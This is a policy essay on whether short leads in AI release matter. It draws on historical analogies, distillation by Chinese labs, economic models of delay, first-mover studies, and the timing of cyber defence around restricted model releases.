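Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, took the second view in his memoirs. He thought Stalin would have pressed on whatever the Americans did, and would have read their restraint as a trick or weakness. He also describes an attempt to find traces of Mike in fresh snow, which failed when a chemist poured the sample down the drain. York's timetable also has a weak point on the American side. The key idea came in 1951 to people who were already working hard on the problem, and it might not have come as quickly to people who had put it aside.

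### Fighters, chips and models

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that Germany's quick reply to the Dreadnought would be much harder to repeat today. "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet", their 2019 paper in *International Security*, compares the German effort with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. The F-22 entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed in 2017, after years of espionage against American aircraft makers, and the Gillis doubt that it is as good, particularly because China has struggled to build engines for it.

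Some researchers argue that modern weapons are hard to copy for two reasons. First, a modern weapon has far more parts than an old one, and the parts can interfere with each other in ways that designers discover only by building and testing. Second, the knowledge of how to solve these problems has become harder to write down. Teams build it up over years of working together, so a thief who takes the drawings does not get it. An imitator therefore needs an industry nearly as advanced as the one it is copying.

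Advanced chips fit this theory well. A thief who stole a chip's design would still need a factory able to make it. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for such factories, and China can't buy them. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

Rivals can steal AI models or learn the methods used to train them, as Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained to senators in April 2026. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fill a file of perhaps several terabytes. Whoever steals that file has the model's capabilities without the team or the months of research that produced them (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). An important training method may take only a sentence to describe, and researchers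 take such methods with them when they change employers.

Some copying doesn't require theft. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Unlike a fighter such as the F-22, an American model can also help rivals improve their own, because anyone with an account can question it and train another model on its replies.

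The Gillis argument explains why China remains behind. Developers learn much of what they know from experiments, which need chips. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy everything they needed. The argument is a good guide to how long China will be short of chips, but not to how long any single American model will stay unmatched.

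### What drafting is worth

China learns from American models, and the American lead is six to seven months. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if China could not learn from them. The difference is the time China saves by doing so, and most of it comes from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.

The Institute started from computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute thinks this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how models have improved with computing power in the past. It then used the results of distillation experiments, including DeepSeek's with its R1 model, to estimate that distillation closes about half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

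Sixteen is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, the leader gains 3.25 months from each, and a ratio of *r* gives

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(r).

Distillation recovers 6.5 months, or two doublings of computing power, so it helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, rented access to foreign data centres supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. At 3.25 months per doubling, losing both would set China back just under three months.

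Both steps in the Institute's estimate are uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, 16 times the computing power is worth 14 to 29 months, and drafting would have to make up eight to 22 of those months to explain a lag of six or seven.

The lag may be longer, however. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. If the private tests are the better guide, drafting can account for only three to five of the 13 months.

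The experiments on distillation are just as inconclusive. Epoch AI considers them weak, patchy evidence that distillation makes computing power go several times further. By the Institute's rule, a threefold gain would be worth five months and a sixfold gain more than eight. The gain also depends on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics contest. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. A follower still needs enough chips to train and run a large model.

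Other published figures are probably not independent confirmation. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same Institute, puts the lead at eight months and says that stopping distillation could add about seven, a figure it takes from an unnamed industry estimate. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes an estimate by Saif Khan, who co-wrote that report, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

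### Whether China needs to distil

Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale, sending them millions of questions and training their own models on the answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that they can also use an American model to clean their training data and to mark their own model's attempts at difficult problems. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, three companies exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months.

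CNAS infers that distillation must be valuable because these companies put so much effort into it, which would otherwise be "a remarkable strategic error". But a company may also distil because it is the cheapest of several methods that would work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues this from experience. Zyphra also prefers distillation to paying human experts for data, because experts are slow and expensive. China has plenty of experts and could use them if it had to. The post adds that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come later from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes.

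CNAS partly answers this by pointing out that a model with a better starting point solves more of those problems and so learns more from them, and that China's industry for supplying expert data is underdeveloped. Given the Zyphra argument, though, the 6.5 months may be only what China would lose at first, before its companies had built a substitute.

Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason China keeps up, and says public information does not show how large its role is. A direct test would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outsider has the model or the data.

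A rougher test may come soon, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning and look harder for suspicious accounts. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that distillers are getting 90 to 99 per cent less data. But distillers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, which are what they need to train a programming assistant.

If distillation saves Chinese labs half a year, curbs on it should now start to delay their releases, and one has slipped. Zhipu expected to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but it may not appear until early 2027 or later, according to a Reuters report that Lin cites in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. However, an American rule restricting China's use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, so either that rule or the distillation curbs could have caused the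 delay. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that curbs on distillation should mostly slow the updates between big releases, while a shortage of computing power should delay the big releases themselves. If he is right, the GLM-5.5 delay is stronger evidence of a computing shortage than of the effect of distillation curbs.

### What a delayed release costs

If American companies finished their models on schedule but released every one six months late, they would lose much less than their whole lead, according to ChinaTalk, though simple subtraction suggests they would lose all of it. The delay would also slow Chinese developers. If they gain about six months from American models, waiting six months longer for each one should set them back by about as much.

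With one change, the earlier example of a leader who stops shows how this would happen. As before, the leader is six points ahead and gains a point a month, and drafting supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress. This time the leader keeps improving its models but releases nothing new for six months, then resumes releases, each six months later than planned. The follower can learn only from released models.

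| Months since the delay began | Lead of the best unreleased model | Lead of the best released model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 points | 6 points |
| 6 | 8 points | 2 points |
| 12 | 10 points | 4 points |
| 18 | 11 points | 5 points |
| Eventually | 12 points | 6 points |

The lead in released models drops by four points, then recovers as the follower runs out of new material and slows down. The lead in unreleased models keeps growing until it has doubled. A military with early access to the unreleased models would be better placed against its rival throughout, while a company competing for ordinary customers would be worse off for well over a year.

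The recovery depends on drafting. If drafting supplied half of the follower's progress instead of four-fifths, the lead in released models would fall to 1.3 points and recover to only about 4.3 after 18 months. With no drafting, it would fall to zero and stay there.

The argument also assumes that the leader's research continues at full speed. If a rule stopped companies from training new models, the follower would also gain on the leader's unreleased models. Even a delay in release may slow research somewhat, since a company that can't sell its newest model has less money to develop the next one. A partial slowdown might be tolerable. By the Institute's conversion, American laboratories would eventually lose about three months of lead if they gave up half the computing power they use to develop models.

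Theft is a more serious problem. If a developer holds a model for six months before release, spies have those months to try to steal the weights. If they succeed, the rival's army may be using the model before the public in the leading country has heard of it. Toner lists several thefts from the industry, including a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messages and the theft in spring 2026 of four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. Neither involved the weights of a frontier model, but both show that companies with strong reasons to protect their secrets have failed to do so.

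A delay by one company would also achieve little if its competitors kept releasing equally good models, because Chinese developers could learn from those instead. And a company that withholds a model but publishes its test scores still encourages its rivals to match it. Epoch AI compares the effect of a breakthrough to that of the first four-minute mile, because once other laboratories know that something is possible, they put much more effort into doing it.

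Finally, the follower's own research may be faster than the estimates assume. Moonshot attributes the improvement in Kimi K3 to changes in the model's design and denies that it came from distillation. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House says that it did come from distillation and that Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand. Outsiders can't settle this from public evidence. If Moonshot is right, a delay in American releases would shrink the lead by more than the table indicates, as it would have in York's worst case.

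### Answers that need no better model

China may not need to match American models for some purposes. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models that are a year or two behind and putting them into large numbers of robots, drones and missile-targeting systems. The smarter American model might then be "sitting in a data center answering user queries" while the Chinese one was running in those systems.

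This is one blogger's reading of Chinese policy, and it exaggerates how idle American models are, but it does identify the tasks for which a rival doesn't need a copy. A drone needs a model good enough to find its target. Once both sides have such a model, a better one adds little, and the number of drones matters more. Greater numbers are unlikely to make up for a weaker model in finding software flaws, because a slightly better model may find a flaw that the weaker one never would.

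### Gilad Abiri and the lead that keeps being replaced

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI disappear too fast to be worth any sacrifice of safety. He criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country should give up oversight of AI to stay ahead. This belief assumes, among other things, that a burst of speed creates a durable advantage. His main evidence against that assumption is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

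Other analysts also expected short leads. Lim (2025) reports in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S* that in March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two. Yet the lead Abiri described as collapsing still existed at the end of 2026 and was hardly shorter in months. His percentages, like Bloomberg Intelligence's, depend on where the scale starts.

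The advantage from any particular model disappears in months. By the time China has matched it, American companies have usually released a better one. Copying may even help keep American companies ahead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade his company's AI division to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one of his reported reasons was that a developer who copies Claude can keep closing the gap but will find it hard to overtake.

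Abiri's conclusion can still hold after this correction. A safety review that delays every American model by a month shortens the lead in released models by at most a month, from six and a half months to five and a half. The loss doesn't grow with each new model, because every release moves back by the same month. If Chinese developers depend on American releases, their own models will be delayed too, and the lead will shrink by less. In return, the review can catch dangerous faults in every model. Someone who opposes it has to argue either that it would slow research as well as releases, or that a single model will matter so much that having it a month earlier is worth more than all the reviews.

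## Whether a lead in release changes economic outcomes

An army may need a better model before a particular battle, but most companies can use one whenever it arrives. If it comes three months late, their savings start three months later but are then as large as they would have been. The economic cost of a late release therefore depends on whether it only delays the benefits or prevents some of them.

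### Late benefits and lost benefits

Suppose a new generation of AI models raises a country's output by 1 per cent once firms have adopted it, and a delay holds up every firm by three months. The country loses 1 per cent of its output for those three months, or 0.25 per cent of one year's output. For an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American one, that is a one-time loss of $75 billion. A year later, the economy would be as large as if the delay had never happened.

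The loss is lasting only if customers, technical standards or skilled people settle elsewhere during the delay and stay there. Let *b* be the benefit as a share of annual output, *d* the delay in years, *s* the share of the benefit that goes elsewhere for good, and *r* the rate at which people discount future losses. Then, roughly,

total loss = b × d + s × b/r.

With a benefit of 1 per cent, a delay of a quarter of a year and a discount rate of 4 per cent, the first term is 0.25 per cent of a year's output. If the whole benefit went elsewhere for good, the second term would be 25 per cent, a hundred times as much. The two terms are equal if *s* is 1 per cent. A three-month delay could therefore be expensive even if only a small part of the benefit moved abroad, but that part would have to stay there.

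A rule that delays every model reduces total output more than a single delay does. If a new generation arrived each year and added 1 per cent to output, a standing delay of three months would keep output about 0.25 per cent lower while the rule lasted. The economy would grow at the same rate but three months behind, unless the models also sped up AI research.

A late release may not delay every firm. A firm that needs two years to tidy its data loses nothing if the model is released in the third month, and a firm whose domestic supplier is late can often buy from a foreign one.

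### What America would have done without railways

Railways spread so widely in the nineteenth century that many historians thought the American economy could not have grown as it did without them. Robert Fogel, who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, objected in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) that a technology can drive out its rivals by being only slightly cheaper. To find out what railways were worth, he asked how much more it would have cost to move the same goods by the next-best means. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives the formula for what Fogel called the social saving:

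social saving = (unit cost without the technology − unit cost with it) × quantity used with it.

If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million.

How much railways saved Americans depends heavily on the alternative. Compared with wagons alone, they saved more than a third of national income in 1890. But boats could have carried much of the freight, and Fogel used detailed maps to plan 5,000 miles of extra canals that he thought would have covered their costs. Even on the assumptions least favourable to his argument, he found that railways saved no more than 4.7 per cent of national product on freight.

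The economic historian Lance Davis restates Fogel's conclusion as a delay. He writes that without railways, Americans would have taken until 31 March 1890 to reach the income per head they actually had on 1 January. A three-month delay is hard to reconcile with 4.7 per cent. If income per head was growing by 2 per cent a year, three months of growth comes to about 0.5 per cent, close to Fogel's figure of 0.6 per cent for long-distance shipments of farm goods alone. At that rate, making up 4.7 per cent would have taken more than two years.

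Fogel's method can overstate a technology's benefit because it assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. He accepted this criticism in 1979 and reported that a more realistic assumption would cut his estimate of the saving on farm goods by 28 per cent.

It can also understate the benefit, because cheap transport changes the rest of the economy. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) measures this effect with manufacturing census records. Factories spent an average of about 80 cents on labour, materials and capital for every dollar of revenue, which suggests they were producing too little, perhaps because they could not borrow enough to expand. When a railway brought such a factory more customers, each extra dollar of sales earned about 20 cents more than it cost to produce. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railways, American productivity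 in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower, on top of the 2.7 per cent loss from higher transport costs that they take from Fogel. The combined loss is about three times Fogel's figure.

They also doubt that canals could have replaced much of the network. Donaldson and Hornbeck's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for farming. Without railways, American farmland would have lost 60 per cent of its value, and extra canals would have prevented little of that loss.

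Hornbeck and Rotemberg's result suggests that the direct saving from a late AI model, compared with the previous model, may be only a third of the true benefit. If so, the delay in the first example would cause a one-time loss of 0.75 per cent of a year's output instead of 0.25.

One scenario does include something like a lasting loss. If America had had no railways, and fewer immigrants had come as a result, its productivity would have been 27 per cent lower. But those people would have settled elsewhere because America had no railways at all, not because it got them three months late.

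### Jeffrey Ding and the spread of technology

The first country to have a technology may not gain the most from it. According to the leading-sector view, however, a country that dominates an important new industry early earns near-monopoly profits and can become the leading power. A book review published by the IMF (2024) names Paul Kennedy, who wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, among the historians who popularised this view. If it is right, even a short lead in AI might matter a great deal, because it could decide which country dominates the industry.

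The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that economic power shifts to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology fastest through its whole economy. Such a technology, like electricity, has uses in most industries. Spreading it takes many ordinary engineers to adapt it to particular jobs, which is more than a few brilliant inventors can do. According to Chang Che's *New Yorker* article on the book, as quoted by the publisher, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries that supposedly made America the leading economy.

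Japan is one of Ding's cases. In the 1980s its companies dominated consumer electronics, and on the leading-sector view Japan should have overtaken the United States. In the first half of the 1990s, its total output reached 71 per cent of America's and its output per head about 85 per cent, before Japan fell back. Ding argues that this happened because American firms used computers in many more industries, including services, which produced the American productivity boom of the 1990s.

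In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang objects that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States and was unwilling to reform its economy, which grew by less than 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that he measures efficiency as well as size, and that by this standard Japan was a serious challenger. Kang's point about reform is harder to dismiss, and Japanese share and property prices also collapsed after 1990. Slow adoption of computers may have held Japan back, but one case isn't enough to establish that it was the main cause of the slow growth.

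Daniel Drezner argues in the same roundtable that Ding's theory is of little use to policymakers, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose and their effects take decades to appear. That delay suggests that a head start of a few months makes little difference, as with weapons that take more than a decade to deliver.

The United States and China now follow strategies that resemble the two theories. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an American bet on having the most capable models and a Chinese bet on the wide use of cheap, "good enough" models. Ding's theory favours the Chinese strategy, but he thinks the United States is better placed to train the people who will spread AI through the economy.

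### Whether the first company keeps the market

Companies that reach a market first have several ways to keep it. Customers who know that one product works may not risk trying another, switching may be expensive, and the first company can sign up scarce suppliers. Studies in the 1980s seemed to confirm the advantage, finding that pioneers held about 30 per cent of their markets. One estimated that the second company to enter could expect only 71 per cent of the first one's share.

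Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, thought that many of these supposed pioneers had not been first. The main databases covered only surviving companies and relied on someone at each company to say when it had entered the market. In one of them, 52 per cent of businesses claimed to be pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead searched old magazines and books to find out who had been first. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and in 36 of those categories they could trace the pioneer clearly enough to measure its success.

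| | First company to sell the product | Market leader when sales began to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Later failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still market leader | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered their markets an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. MITS sold a personal computer in 1975, six years before IBM. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers. The gap was sometimes shorter. Remington-Rand sold its first mainframe computer in 1951, and IBM followed in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

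The table does not show that companies do better by waiting. Golder and Tellis picked the early leaders because they had already succeeded, so the right-hand column leaves out every late entrant that failed. They also counted a pioneer as a failure if it stopped selling under its original brand. A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought this made the 47 per cent failure rate too high, because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit. The study also measured market share, not profit, so some of the failures may have made good money while they had no competitors.

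Of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983, which suggests that market leadership can last for decades. Defenders of the early-mover advantage could also cite this list, but Golder and Tellis found that most of these long-lived leaders had not been first. Their evidence suggests that companies usually win leadership by investing heavily once a market starts to grow, rather than by opening the market.

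Being first seems to help least when technology improves quickly. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a later study of 36 product categories, finds that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. They also did worse where customers cared more about quality than variety. Both conditions apply to AI models, but most of the gaps in these studies lasted years, so they are weak evidence about a gap of three months.

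### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, understand speech and translate between languages. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could use such machines to take over the computer industry and then gain an advantage in every business that depended on knowledge. They wanted a national American programme, and suggested that without one the United States might become the first great agrarian society of the postindustrial age.

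Governments took the warning seriously. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion over the next decade on its Strategic Computing programme, which it had promoted partly as an answer to Japan. Britain also started its own programme.

The Japanese researchers built working computers with hundreds of processors, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. They had designed special hardware for programs based on formal logic, which most customers did not want. Ordinary chips also improved so fast that cheap workstations could soon do the same work. In June 1992, after Japan had spent about $400 million, the ministry offered to give the project's software away, even to foreigners, as Andrew Pollack reported in the *New York Times*.

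Japan's failure shows how badly experts can misjudge which technology will be valuable. A rival that had rushed to copy the Japanese machines would have found no market for them. The American response was less wasteful than that, because DARPA also paid for research on speech recognition and self-driving vehicles that proved useful later and would have been worth funding without a race. Japan never gained the lead that Feigenbaum and McCorduck feared, so its failure can't show that such a lead would have been harmless.

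### The race to 5G

Claims about 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, were more precise. In 2018 CTIA, the lobby group for American mobile operators, said that leadership in 4G had secured American companies $125 billion in revenue that might otherwise have gone abroad. In April 2019 President Trump called 5G "a race America must win" and promised three million jobs and $500 billion for the economy, figures from a study by the consultancy Accenture for CTIA.

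Those figures were estimates of what America would gain by building 5G networks, not of the extra gain from building them first. A country that built the same networks a year later would still get most of the benefits, but with a year's delay. The $500 billion could support an argument for racing only if most of it would go permanently to the country that built first.

The history of 4G gives little reason to expect that a lead in release changes economic outcomes. The first commercial 4G networks opened in Stockholm and Oslo in December 2009, a year before Verizon's in the United States, but Sweden and Norway did not come to dominate the smartphone business. Apple had opened its App Store in 2008, when its customers were still using slower networks. American companies probably benefited from 4G because they already made the phones and software that people wanted to use on it.

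South Korea was the first country to launch 5G for smartphones, by a few hours. Its operators switched on their networks late on 3 April 2019, two days early, after hearing that Verizon might go first. In 2023 the country's competition regulator fined the three operators 33.6 billion won, about $25 million, for exaggerating 5G speeds. They had advertised up to 20 gigabits a second, but customers got less than one on average. The government also took back the fastest frequencies because the operators had not built the base stations they had promised.

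5G gave Koreans faster downloads than 4G had, but the driverless cars and remote surgery that forecasters had predicted did not become everyday uses of the network. In 2022 Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that China was far ahead in 5G, with average speeds of about 300 megabits a second compared with 75 in America. America's slower 5G was no obstacle to ChatGPT, which an American company released later that year and which works well on 4G.

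### What firms have gained from AI so far

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Official American surveys find much lower use, below one firm in five at the end of 2025, partly because they include many very small businesses.

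Effects on profit are also modest. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 39 per cent of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit, and most of them attributed less than 5 per cent of that profit to it. JPMorganChase reports that American companies spent an estimated $490 billion on AI in 2025, while the productivity gains that would justify the spending had yet to appear in the economy as a whole. Those gains may still come. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains from computers appeared in those statistics in the following decade.

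The executives in the 2026 survey expected AI to raise their output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If new frontier models keep appearing every four to six months, that period will include six to nine generations, each adding roughly 0.1 per cent to output. Delaying one of them by three months would reduce a year's output by 0.02 to 0.03 per cent. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $7 billion to $10 billion, compared with the $75 billion in the first example.

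Executives may well be underestimating AI, as people often do with new technologies. If their estimates are too low by a factor of ten, the delay would again cost about $75 billion or somewhat more. The loss would still be temporary unless customers left and did not return.

### Whether customers stay or switch

OpenAI, the first company to sell a widely used chatbot, had about half of the business market for AI models at the end of 2023. By the middle of 2025 its share had fallen to 25 per cent and Anthropic's had risen to 32 per cent, according to a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. This looks like another case of a pioneer losing its market.

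Yet only 11 per cent of customers in the survey had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23 per cent had changed nothing. Both results can be true if the market is growing fast, because a company can lose its lead by missing new customers while keeping most of its old ones. A company that releases late is therefore probably most at risk of losing customers who are choosing a supplier for the first time.

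OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use many companies' models through one account, has more direct evidence on how long programmers stay with a model. With the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, it analysed records covering 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Most users left a model within a few months, but when a model was the first to do a certain job well, its earliest users stayed longer than later ones. About 40 per cent of the early users of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still using them after five months.

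Being first therefore brings some loyalty, but most of these users still left within half a year. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching models easy, so other companies' customers probably stay longer. A bank that has tested one model for a year and built its software around it won't change supplier just because another model scores two points higher on a benchmark.

Customers who switch to foreign suppliers during a delay may stay with them for a few weeks, for years or permanently. Suppose the benefit is worth 1 per cent of output, and a three-month delay sends 10 per cent of it to foreign suppliers for two years before the customers return. The country then loses another 0.2 per cent of a year's output, slightly less than it lost from the delay itself. If the customers never returned, it would lose 2.5 per cent.

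JPMorganChase judges that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. It reports that Chinese open-weight models are gaining customers around the world, which may let China influence technical standards. This judgment is qualitative, and the customers may be less attached than it implies, since a firm that runs an open-weight model can replace it with another. Many of these customers also choose Chinese models because they are inexpensive and customers can run them themselves, and releasing an expensive, closed American model a month earlier would offer neither advantage.

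Anthropic could test this with its own records. When it had to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers all lost the model at the same time, for 19 days, and for a reason unrelated to its quality. The company can see how many of them cut their spending during those days and how many had returned by the autumn. This would be better evidence on the lasting effect of a short delay than any of the surveys.

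## Short leads in cyber attack and defence

Cyber operations are the strongest case for the claim that a few months matter. A company that gets a better model three months late usually loses three months of savings. But if its software has a serious flaw, it can lose far more, because an attacker may find the flaw during those months and use it to steal data or shut down machines.

Security teams can use a new model as soon as they have access to it, and it can be useful even in peacetime because cyber attacks happen every day. But the gains are temporary, because a flaw is useful to an attacker only until users install a fix. Finding the flaw early helps defenders only if the fix arrives before the attack.

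### Comparing three times

Whether early access to a model protects a defender depends on three times. The *repair time* is how long defenders need to find a flaw with the new model, write a repair and get users to install it. The *access time* is how long after the defenders attackers get an equally good model. The *use time* is how long attackers then need to find the same flaw and carry out an attack. Defenders are in time if

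repair time < access time + use time.

Suppose attackers get an equal model two months after the defenders and need another month to use it. The defenders then have three months for repairs, instead of the one month they would have if both sides got the model at the same time. Early access prevents the attack only if the repair takes between one and three months. A faster repair would be finished in time anyway, and a slower one would be too late either way.

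Attackers need only one open flaw, so defenders have to repair all of them. Suppose a company has ten flaws, which are repaired independently, and each open flaw has the same chance of repair every month. If the average repair time is *m* months, the chance that a flaw is repaired within *t* months is 1 − e^(−t/m). Suppose also that defenders have one month before the attack without early access and three months with it. With an average repair time of one month, each flaw has a 63 per cent chance of repair within one month and 95 per cent within three. The chance that all ten are repaired before the attack is then about 1 per cent without early access and 60 per cent with it. With an average of 12 months, that chance is less than one in a million in both cases, so the two extra months make almost no difference to it.

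The same reasoning applies to a country that wants to attack. If its hackers get the better model first, the target can't use an equal model to find its own flaws until later. Hackers who need a month to attack would fail against a target that repairs its flaws in two weeks, but would succeed if they had a two-month lead. Against a target that takes six months, they would succeed without any lead. So for attackers too, a short lead changes the result mainly when the other side repairs its flaws quickly.

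Many software flaws take time to repair. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), people who find a flaw usually keep it secret for 90 days or until about 45 days after a repair is available, whichever comes first, so that users can update their software. A two-month lead is shorter than the time the industry normally allows.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried such a head start. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, because it thought the software industry needed time to prepare for a model so good at finding flaws. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Engadget's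 *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that it later invited about 150 more organisations.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, so the first partners had two months before everyone else could use a comparable model. But Fable 5 had safeguards against being used for hacking, so the more important date for attackers was when an equally good model without those safeguards arrived.

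Anthropic did not predict when that would be. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) records the expectation on the day of the announcement that such abilities would spread before long. In May the company wrote that similar models would "soon" be more broadly available. These forecasts are so vague that they would be hard to prove wrong. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a more specific estimate from June, when Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, said open-source models might be only five to seven months behind the leaders. A gap of that length, counted from 7 April, would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between early September and early November.

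### How soon other models matched it

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, and GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap between them varies by test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 70 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 66 per cent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent.

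Open-weight models took longer. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated company network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

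The range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the network attack, the DeepSeek model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when new. But a long run with the DeepSeek model cost about $1 at its advertised price, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either Opus model.

These lags were measured in calendar time against Claude models released before Mythos Preview. UK AISI warned that they did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps in ability it had seen from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

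Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, did not repeat them. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench in a joint British and American test, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, full control of the target program, on any of the 41 tasks, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) also records that Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two best publicly released American models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a complete success shows only that a model can break into a small, weakly defended network.

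The American average of 76.2 per cent makes Kimi K3 look further behind Mythos Preview than it was. Mythos Preview had scored 57 per cent in CAISI's own test earlier that month, so the average probably came mainly from newer models. The relevant comparison for the April head start is between Kimi K3's 32 per cent and Mythos Preview's 57 per cent, and it also shows that the head start was not over in July.

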